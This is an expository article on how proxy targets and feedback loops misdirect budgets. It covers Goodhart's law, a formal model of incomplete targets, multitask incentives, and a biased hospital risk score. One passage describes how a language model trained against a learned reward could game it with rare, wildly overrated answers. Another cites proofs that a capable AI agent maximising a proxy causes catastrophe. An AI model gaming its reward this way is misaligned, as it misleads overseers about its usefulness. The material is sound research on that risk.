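# How automated systems direct growing resources toward the wrong target

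## How a measured target comes to direct money, attention and labour

Governments, companies and online platforms use software to help decide where money, staff time, attention and computing power go. The software can only use recorded quantities, which usually capture only part of what people want, so resources can go to the wrong place. Sometimes this happens only once, but in other systems each misallocation makes the next more likely, and the error grows along with the budget. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have described parts of this process, mostly under different names.

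In an imaginary town library, the council wants residents to find the books and information they need. This is the *underlying goal*, which no instrument can measure directly. The lending software records each loan, so the council adopts the number of loans as its *proxy target*, the measurable quantity it tries to increase in place of the goal. The *resource*, the scarce thing the system hands out, is the yearly book budget. The *allocation rule*, the procedure that turns scores into shares, gives each subject the same fraction of next year's budget as it had of this year's loans.

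Software, librarians, readers, publishers and council rules together make up a *socio-technical system*. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) describes such systems as combinations of technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules rather than organisations. Its example is a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Whether citizens are treated fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether the accused can appeal. Similarly, the library's loan count determines its budget only because of the council's rule.

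The council could hardly drop the proxy and fund usefulness directly. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that proxies are almost inevitable in complex systems with a goal. Whoever runs such a system cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and must rank the options on a single scale to choose between them. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds that time is also limited, since a journal, for example, must accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether its result will replicate. A proxy therefore always leaves out some things people value. Loan counts omit reading inside the building and questions to the librarian, and they treat a book that changed someone's career the same as one returned unopened.

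### Ways for a target to be wrong

Suppose the library buys books using software that forecasts next year's loans. If the forecasts are poor, the shelves fill with gardening books that nobody borrows, and better data or statistics would fix that. Any spending that is still misdirected when the forecasts are perfect is due to the target. If the target is wrong, more accurate forecasts only make the library buy the wrong books more reliably.

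The two faults are easy to confuse, because a model can do very well in tests against the recorded quantity. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives an example from criminal justice, where courts want to know who will reoffend but the data show only whom the police rearrested. If the police are more likely to arrest some groups than others for the same conduct, the gap is systematic, and accuracy on rearrest does not guarantee accuracy on reoffence. Researchers often assume instead that such a gap is random noise, which would do limited damage. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls this mismatch "target misalignment", while *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "target variable bias".

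Recording something closer to the goal helps, but *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that it cannot remove the problem completely. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know how ill the patient would become without treatment. Hospital records can't show this, because their data on how ill patients became already reflect the treatment those patients had.

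A target can also serve the people who set it while failing others. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) separate internal stakeholders, who set the objective, from external ones, who live with the result but had no say in it. In their example, a company assigns staff to time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting. Managers get the shorter queues they asked for, but employees lose informal talk, which was left out of the schedule's objective. Economists would call this loss an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. Nokhiz and colleagues expect falling morale and trust to eventually affect the company's own performance, making the target wrong for managers too. Until then, managers have little reason of their own to change it.

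### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. It is now best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

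*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a narrower definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms.

- *Regressional*: whoever picks the highest scores also picks the largest errors in the measure, so the goal falls short of what the scores suggest.
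- *Extremal*: selection pushes the measure to values so unusual that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds there.
- *Causal*: the person in charge intervenes and thereby breaks the link, as a teacher does who raises the marks and leaves the learning where it was.
- *Adversarial*: other people with goals of their own respond to the measure in ways that break the link.

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is often mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to predict, because behaviour can change sharply once a system scales up.

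Recent mathematical work shows how far the slogan overstates the law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal), the top scores come more from the discrepancy than from the goal, and among them a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. The harm also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable AI agent causes catastrophe when it maximises a proxy that carries too little information about the true goal. An agent whose capabilities are kept low enough can still use a proxy to improve on the present state of affairs.

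John and colleagues argue that the pressure arises only if the score has consequences for those who earn it and can be raised without advancing the goal. Even then, they write, failure does not have to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also denies that stronger optimisation always hurts.

### Errors that stop and errors that grow

If a library spends a single bequest according to last year's loans, some of the money goes to the wrong books. The waste may be large, but it does not affect the next decision. Engineers call such a system open-loop because its output is not fed back as input. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to automated decisions, then classifies the ways a decision can influence later ones.

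One way a measured target comes to direct resources is through *selective data*, records that exist only for the cases to which the system gave resources. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the skills only of the applicants it hired. The lender therefore learns of its mistake when it accepts someone who defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Likewise, if a library has no books on a subject, it records no loans for that subject, which looks like a lack of demand the next year.

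People can also drop out of the data by leaving. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of them less interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. The less interested group shrank from 504 to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed about that size. A feedback loop can also reduce bias, depending on what it feeds back into the system. In another of their simulations, the system started out underestimating one group's interest, but each round brought accurate new information about that group, and the bias almost disappeared.

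In *reinvestment*, whatever scores well receives more resources, grows, and so claims a larger share next time. This can happen even when the data have no gaps. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled laboratories that compete on publications. A laboratory that puts less effort into each study can run more studies, and it publishes more papers and more false discoveries. The most productive laboratories are more likely to have "child" laboratories, which inherit their level of effort, so low effort spreads without any laboratory cheating or planning. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* reproduced the decline in quality. In 2023, Smaldino and McElreath published a correction for a coding error in how the simulated laboratories chose to replicate earlier work, but the conclusions did not change.

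A simulation can show that such a loop is possible, but not that it explains the state of science. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed sixty years of behavioural research and found no improvement in statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, despite repeated warnings. That is consistent with their account, but also with others. Braganza thinks models of this kind leave out an important motive, scientists' concern for good science. In a simulation with agents who cared about the shared goal, that concern limited the drift toward the proxy, though strong competition could leave them unable to act on it.

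Reinvestment is closely related to *supply response*, in which people or firms produce more of whatever earns the reward. John and colleagues retell how French colonial officials in Hanoi paid one cent for each rat's tail in 1902. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Tailless rats appeared in the streets, perhaps spared so they could breed, and some people began to farm rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

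When people respond to a target by producing more of what it measures, the result need not be bad. If a college publishes its admission criteria, some applicants will become better students and others will only get better at the test. Money tied to a proxy target encourages both responses, because the target doesn't distinguish between them.

Selective data and reinvestment can occur together, but they need different checks. A lender can gather the data it lacks by approving a few applicants whom its model would refuse. A similar experiment would not have helped the Hanoi officials, because their count of tails was already accurate.

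### Two activities and one budget

The smallest example of reinvestment has two activities, X and Y, and a budget initially split evenly between them. A unit spent on X scores 1.1 on the proxy target and is worth 0.5 to the people concerned. A unit spent on Y scores 1.0 and is worth 1.0. Each round, the allocation rule multiplies each activity's share by its score, then rescales the shares to sum to one.

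In the first round X goes from 0.50 to 0.50 × 1.1 = 0.55, while Y stays at 0.50. Dividing both by their sum, 1.05, gives X a share of 0.524 and Y a share of 0.476. The average score is now 0.524 × 1.1 + 0.476 × 1.0 = 1.052, and the average worth is 0.524 × 0.5 + 0.476 × 1.0 = 0.738. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the shares, so after *n* rounds X holds 1.1ⁿ units for every unit Y holds, and its share is 1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1).

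| Round | Units of X per unit of Y | Share of X | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.050 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% | 1.052 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 62% | 1.062 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 72% | 1.072 | 0.639 |
| 25 | 10.83 | 92% | 1.092 | 0.542 |

The reported measure must improve in every round, because under this rule the average score rises by the variance of the scores across the budget divided by the current average, and a variance is never negative. Average worth changes by the covariance of score and worth, divided by the same average. In the first round the covariance is −0.0125 and the average score is 1.05, so average worth falls by about 0.012, from 0.750 to 0.738. A manager who sees only the scores sees steady improvement, which is one of several reasons the process can go unnoticed.

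Nothing in the example collapses in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. X scores 1.1 and is worth 0.5 at the start and at the end, nobody games anything, and the data are complete. The proxy ranked the two activities the wrong way round from the beginning, and the loop put more and more money behind that ranking. (A theorem on incomplete targets gives general conditions under which pursuing the measured part of a goal lowers the whole.)

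Multiplying and rescaling is not harmful in itself either. Biologists use the same scheme, called the replicator dynamic, to describe natural selection. Strategies that do better than average grow in share and the rest shrink (*Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, 2016). *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, is a simple case of the same scheme, with hypotheses in place of activities and their fit to the data as the score. With the worths of X and Y swapped, 25 rounds of the same arithmetic raise average worth from 0.75 to 0.96.

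The size of the gap in scores affects only how fast X's share grows. If X scored 1.01 instead of 1.1, it would take about 96 rounds rather than 10 to reach a 72% share, and an automated system may complete 96 rounds in a day.

The fixed budget matters more. Without the rescaling, Y would keep its original half unit, X would grow to 5.42 units by round 25, and total worth would rise from 0.75 to 3.21. Even someone who measured worth directly could mistake that rise for success, although the same 5.92 units would have been worth 4.44 if they had stayed evenly split.

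## A mathematical model of a fixed budget and an incomplete target

In the example of the two activities, the proxy target ranked X and Y in the wrong order from the first round. A target can also start out right and go wrong later, even if nobody cheats and nobody's values change. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how this happens. The paper describes a person instructing a robot, but the mathematics applies to any process that keeps moving a limited stock of resources toward a measured quantity.

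### Attributes, budget and target

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. More of each is better, and a *utility function* U combines them into a single measure of how well the underlying goal is met. A second function, C, gives the cost of each state of the world, and only states within the budget are feasible. Because C rises with every attribute, someone who has spent the whole budget can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

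The designer gives an optimiser a proxy target that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The others are called *unmeasured attributes*, even if someone could in principle record them. The optimiser changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run it raises the target as high as the budget allows. The model assumes nothing else about the path the optimiser takes.

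Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. To see why, suppose one of them were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, and using that on an attribute in the target would raise the target, so the optimiser would not have finished. This argument holds for a gain of any size, so an optimiser of this kind will give up any amount of an unmeasured attribute for even the smallest rise in the target.

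### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement (meaningful interactions, for instance), the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may total at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Squaring makes each further unit dearer: raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The target contains only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. (Real platforms that rank feeds by predicted engagement face a messier version of the same choice.)

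Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares add up to 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, which uses the whole budget. Utility is 16 and the target is 2. The optimiser then raises the first pair equally and lowers the second pair equally to stay within the budget.

| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Target | Utility |
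|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the target also raises utility until all four attributes reach 5 and utility reaches 20, the highest value the budget allows. After that, each increase in the target reduces diversity and well-being by more than the target gains, so utility falls. When the target reaches 14, utility is back at its starting value. Raising the target by the last 0.14 uses up the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being, and utility ends at 14.1. If the optimiser had stopped 5% short of the highest possible target, utility would have been about 17.9. As with the two activities, the target's value alone does not show that utility is falling.

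An incomplete target can leave people better or worse off than they started. If the target included only ad revenue, utility would end at 10, below the original 16. If it included three of the four attributes, utility would end at 17.3, which is better than 16 but short of 20.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the feed stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Negative values would not increase the loss, because their squares are positive and would use up budget again. The loss can grow without limit only if an attribute can fall very far and keep freeing a little of the budget as it falls.

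An example in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* can be extended to show this. People value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so utility is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The target includes only happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness and utility both end at 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and utility at −5.7. If the floor is −100, happiness is still about 4.32, but utility ends near −96.

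Theorem 2 covers the general case. Its condition concerns the set of states that fit within the budget and provide at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. For every level, however low, this set must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either unaffordable or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any level of utility, a low enough floor under an unmeasured attribute ensures that pursuing an incomplete target eventually takes utility down to that level or below.

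The main step resembles the proof of Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states that reach the named level of utility has the highest target value among them. If the floor is low enough, the optimiser can raise the target above that value by lowering the unmeasured attribute a little further from that state. The states with the highest target values therefore all lie outside the acceptable set.

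Neth finds compactness too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In the example with a floor of 0, someone who starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 gains slightly, with utility rising from 4 to 4.25, while someone who starts with both at 3 falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth also finds compactness too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a target can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

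He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps some unmeasured attribute above its floor. Pursuing the target to the end then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmeasured attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting point. Pursuing the target to the end must then leave people worse off than doing nothing.

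The feed meets Minimal Balance, since its best state has all four attributes at 5. With a starting utility of 16, it does not meet Actual Balance, because a feed with either no well-being or no diversity, and the other three attributes at 5.77, would have a utility of 17.3. Utility still ends below 16, so Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for harm. Given Theorem 1, the start only has to be better than every state in which *all* the unmeasured attributes are at their floors, which is a weaker condition.

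Neth also calculates the most utility worth giving up to measure the goal properly. This is the best feasible utility minus the utility from pursuing the target. For the feed, it is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9.

### Remedies and what each assumes

The simplest remedy is to hold every unmeasured attribute fixed while the optimiser works. Any gain in a suitably built target is then a gain in utility, because no other attribute changes. But the designer would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard. Fixing the unmeasured attributes can also rule out improvement. Diversity and well-being, each fixed at 7, take up 98 of the 100 units in the feed's budget, and the remaining 2 are already divided as well as possible between the other two attributes. The remedy therefore prevents both the eventual loss of 1.9 and the possible gain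 of 4.

Another remedy is to change the target as the world changes. To choose the next target, the designer needs each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the extra cost of that increase:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the attribute's current level. In the feed this works out at 1 divided by twice the level. At the start, ad revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being have 0.07, so the designers had picked the right pair. When all four attributes stand at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1. With the first pair at 7 and the second at 1, the figures have swapped, and the target now mentions exactly the wrong pair.

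Theorem 3 gives a guarantee when the designer puts the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities into the target and scores them by the utility they would produce if everything else stayed as it is now. Within some region around the current state, every *efficient* move that raises the target then also raises utility. An efficient optimiser lowers well-being only as far as the rise in the target requires. Without that assumption, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in this worst case the designer can do no better than switch the optimiser off at once and gain nothing.

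The guarantee does not hold outside the region, so the designer has to recalculate the sensitivities and set a new target. The distance the optimiser can travel between reviews, its top speed multiplied by the interval, must be smaller than the region, so if the speed doubles, the interval must halve. A system that reallocates resources every minute but is reviewed yearly can leave the safe region long before the next review, even if the reviewer always chooses the right target.

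The guarantee for repeated updating also ends eventually, because it requires a clear gap in sensitivity between the attributes in the target and the next most sensitive one. In the feed, the gap closes when every attribute reaches 5, which is also the best state. But it can close much earlier. If three attributes start at 1 and well-being starts at 9.85, the first three are equally sensitive, so the guarantee doesn't cover a target limited to two of them, even though utility is only 12.8.

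Combining the remedies removes that obstacle. At each review, the target includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best feasible outcome. In the feed, the optimiser could first trade diversity for ad revenue until both equal 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement quality in the same way, which raises utility to 20.

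Neth objects that the designer must now be able to measure any attribute when its turn comes, and must also know how utility responds to it. The designer used a proxy because those things were hard to measure. Neth makes a more modest suggestion, which is to pursue the best available target, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling. He admits that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have an unrelated cause, and that institutions sometimes have legal reasons to keep a target that has failed.

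### How much depends on the assumptions

The budget in the model never grows. If better technology raised the feed's limit from 100 to 128 and all of it went to the target, utility would end at 16, the same as at the start. As with the two activities, growth would hide the damage, because users would notice no decline even though the best feasible utility had risen from 20 to 22.6.

The model also assumes strict trade-offs, in which lowering one attribute always makes room to raise others. In practice, unhappy users may leave, which cuts ad revenue. An optimiser that took this into account would stop reducing well-being before it reached zero. Many organisations also start with slack in their budget, so the optimiser can raise the target for a while without lowering anything. Both facts make the model's worst outcomes less likely or slower to arrive, but neither protects an attribute that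 has no effect on the target.

Efficiency matters for the early gains, but the bad final result requires an optimiser that continues until the target can rise no further. Few real organisations are so thorough, though automation brings them closer. The theorems also describe only the long run. Neth notes that they give no rate, so a manager cannot use them to predict whether the turning point is a week or a century away. He adds that the model leaves out uncertainty and people who respond strategically, both of which are common where money is allocated by score.

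### One worker, two tasks

Economists had studied this problem thirty years earlier in the design of pay. In their principal-agent models, a principal pays an agent to work but cannot fully observe what the agent does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the agent several tasks at once. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests did not cover. In the model, a bonus makes the agent work harder but also draws attention away from every task that earns no bonus.

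Their sharpest result concerns a contractor who renovates a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor neglects the unmeasurable tasks entirely, the job is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and for a fixed wage will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes punctuality the most profitable use of an hour, so the contractor puts all their effort into it. The best contract therefore contains no bonus. Earlier theories had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay, but this result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

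In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying, but the best bonus rate falls as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The best rate rises if the tasks support each other, as when teaching basic skills makes higher ones easier to teach. Strict trade-offs matter here for the same reason they do in the feed.

The feed's optimiser always pursues its objective at full strength, while Holmstrom and Milgrom let the principal choose how strong the incentives are, including having none. Their case for a fixed wage depends on an agent who does useful work without a bonus. A ranking algorithm does nothing until somebody gives it an objective, so a designer cannot copy the fixed wage. Designers can more easily apply their recommendation to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. The library from the first example could do something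 similar by setting aside part of its book budget to spend without regard to loan counts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This finding fits their theory, but it does not directly test whether a fixed wage produces better work.

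### Rare but enormous errors

Harm can also arise without any budget, when someone picks the best-scoring of many candidates and the scores contain errors. The mathematics of Goodhart's law showed that the danger then depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are common.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* roughly estimates how selective one can be before selection becomes counter-productive, when the errors follow a power law and the goal has a maximum. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, the limit is close to the top half, so choosing only from the top third can already be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend heavily on the distribution of the goal. In one calculation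 where the goal also followed a power law, but the errors had a thicker tail, harm appeared only among roughly the top one in four million candidates.

The same paper simulates a recommender whose suggestions gradually change a user's tastes, an influence that the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measured score and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the true goal, where the best candidate achieved 56,539. The simulation is too simple to be strong evidence about real recommenders, as the paper acknowledges. But it shows how a feedback loop missing from the test can produce a few enormous errors, and how choosing the highest score then selects an algorithm with such an error.

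*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a common safeguard in the training of language models. Developers train a model to score well on a learned estimate of human approval and penalise it for straying from the original model's behaviour. If the errors in the estimate are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. A model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score, at an arbitrarily small measured distance from the original, by giving a wildly overrated answer on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before. Such a model is no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty makes the model more useful without limit.

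Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, the programs that estimate approval. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so this particular failure probably does not apply to them. The reassuring half of the theory is less secure, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows the error in a measure to depend on the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pursuing the measure still raises the goal. But the paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. So tail thickness alone is not enough to predict the harm. The feed is a simpler example. All its quantities are bounded, so it has no heavy tails. The gap between its target and its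 utility consists of diversity and well-being, and the budget makes both depend on the target.

### Stopping in time

In the feed, stopping at any point after the start and before the target reaches 14 leaves people better off than they were. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a similar result for AI agents of limited capability, called "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts from behaviour chosen without any knowledge of its environment or of what its designer wants. A setting called optimisation pressure controls how far it may depart from that behaviour in pursuit of its target. No matter how few bits of information about the designer's wishes the target may carry, some target within that limit and some level of pressure together produce a better result than the starting behaviour. The only other condition is that the available starting behaviours are not always equally good.

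The proof shows that a suitable pair exists, but not that every flawed target has a useful level of pressure, or how to find that level. The alternative, a target good enough for an agent of unlimited capability, looks far more demanding. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper estimates that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions, because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable. The estimate assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The paper relaxes this assumption only in part, by letting outcomes within a group share a value.

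*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Locating it would require knowing how the errors in the target are distributed, which in turn requires a mathematical statement of the goal that the target replaces. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation and stop early enough to leave a safety margin. The argument that the turning point can't be located in advance is strong, and it applies equally to a budget committee. The size of the margin is harder to settle, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed. Stopping 5% short of the maximum works well for the feed that starts with two attributes at 1 and two at 7. If all four start at 5, any rise in the target lowers utility, so only leaving the feed alone would avoid a loss.

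## Hospital care places assigned by predicted cost

Many American hospitals run *high-risk care management* programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. These services are expensive and places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

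The goal is to give places to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, because it depends on how each patient would fare both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients would benefit most, and most of the software is built on the further assumption that the sickest will be the most expensive.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested the second assumption on a widely used commercial score. Outsiders can rarely examine such products, but this team had the score's inputs, target and predictions, as well as the patients' later health records. The paper doesn't name the seller, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

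### Cost as a stand-in for need

Sicker patients receive more care on average, so cost and need are highly correlated. Insurance claims also record cost for every patient on a single scale. The programmes exist partly to save money, and patients with the largest future bills seemed to offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers only want to forecast spending, and for an insurer with that aim, cost is the right target.

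Cost reflects the illness that doctors treat, so it doesn't measure untreated illness. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per condition on patients with easy access to care, and $1,600 on patients with poor access. A patient with a predicted cost of $8,000 then has four conditions if they have easy access and five if they have poor access. Even if both predictions are exactly right, the score ranks the two patients as equally ill.

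Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of it cannot explain unequal access there. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and to relations between patients and doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

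### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their average age was 51. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Each year the software predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

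Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, gaps of that size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

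The cause was lower spending on Black patients, who cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Part of that gap came from differences in illness, but Black patients still cost $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

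The researchers estimated the effect on places by simulating a programme without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no one could have forecast exactly, so the 46.5% figure is a measure of the gap and not a prediction of who would get places under a better score.

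### A fault that ordinary validation missed

The usual way to test a score is to check its *calibration*, which here means asking whether patients with the same score go on to have the same costs. By that test the software did well. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In symbols, for patients with a given score,

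E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White]

where E stands for the average. A developer who checks only the first line finds almost nothing wrong.

On average, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, but their yearly costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540) and their scores were slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Someone who saw only the average costs and scores might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

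Predicting costs more accurately could not have closed the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Removing race from the inputs could not have closed it either, because the developer had already left race out.

### Three targets compared

The researchers then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None used race, and they differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table shows how much of each outcome came from each model's highest-scoring 3% of patients, and how many of those patients were Black.

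| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. Those selected accounted for 41% more of the illness and almost as much of the avoidable cost (18.2% instead of 18.7%). The main tradeoff was that they accounted for a smaller share of total cost, which matters less here because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and raises spending on primary care and help at home.

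Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. At the same enrolment rates, that share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted conditions at each score level had been chosen. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, while an equal number chosen only by predicted conditions would have accounted for 7.6%. These simulations ignore practical obstacles to enrolment, some of which would remain under any score.

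The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the existing model and its inputs but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Changing the target reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

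### Whether the error feeds on itself

Past costs are among the inputs, so an amplifying loop is possible. Care raises a patient's recorded cost, the higher cost raises next year's score, and the higher score brings more care. Patients who get too little treatment would have low recorded costs and keep their low scores.

The study did not test for such a loop. It compared each year's scores with that year's health and costs, which shows that places went to the wrong patients but not that the error grew. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) states that using expense as a proxy "exacerbates the existing bias", but its results, from a nationally representative survey, show only that models trained to predict high expense reproduce a bias already in the data.

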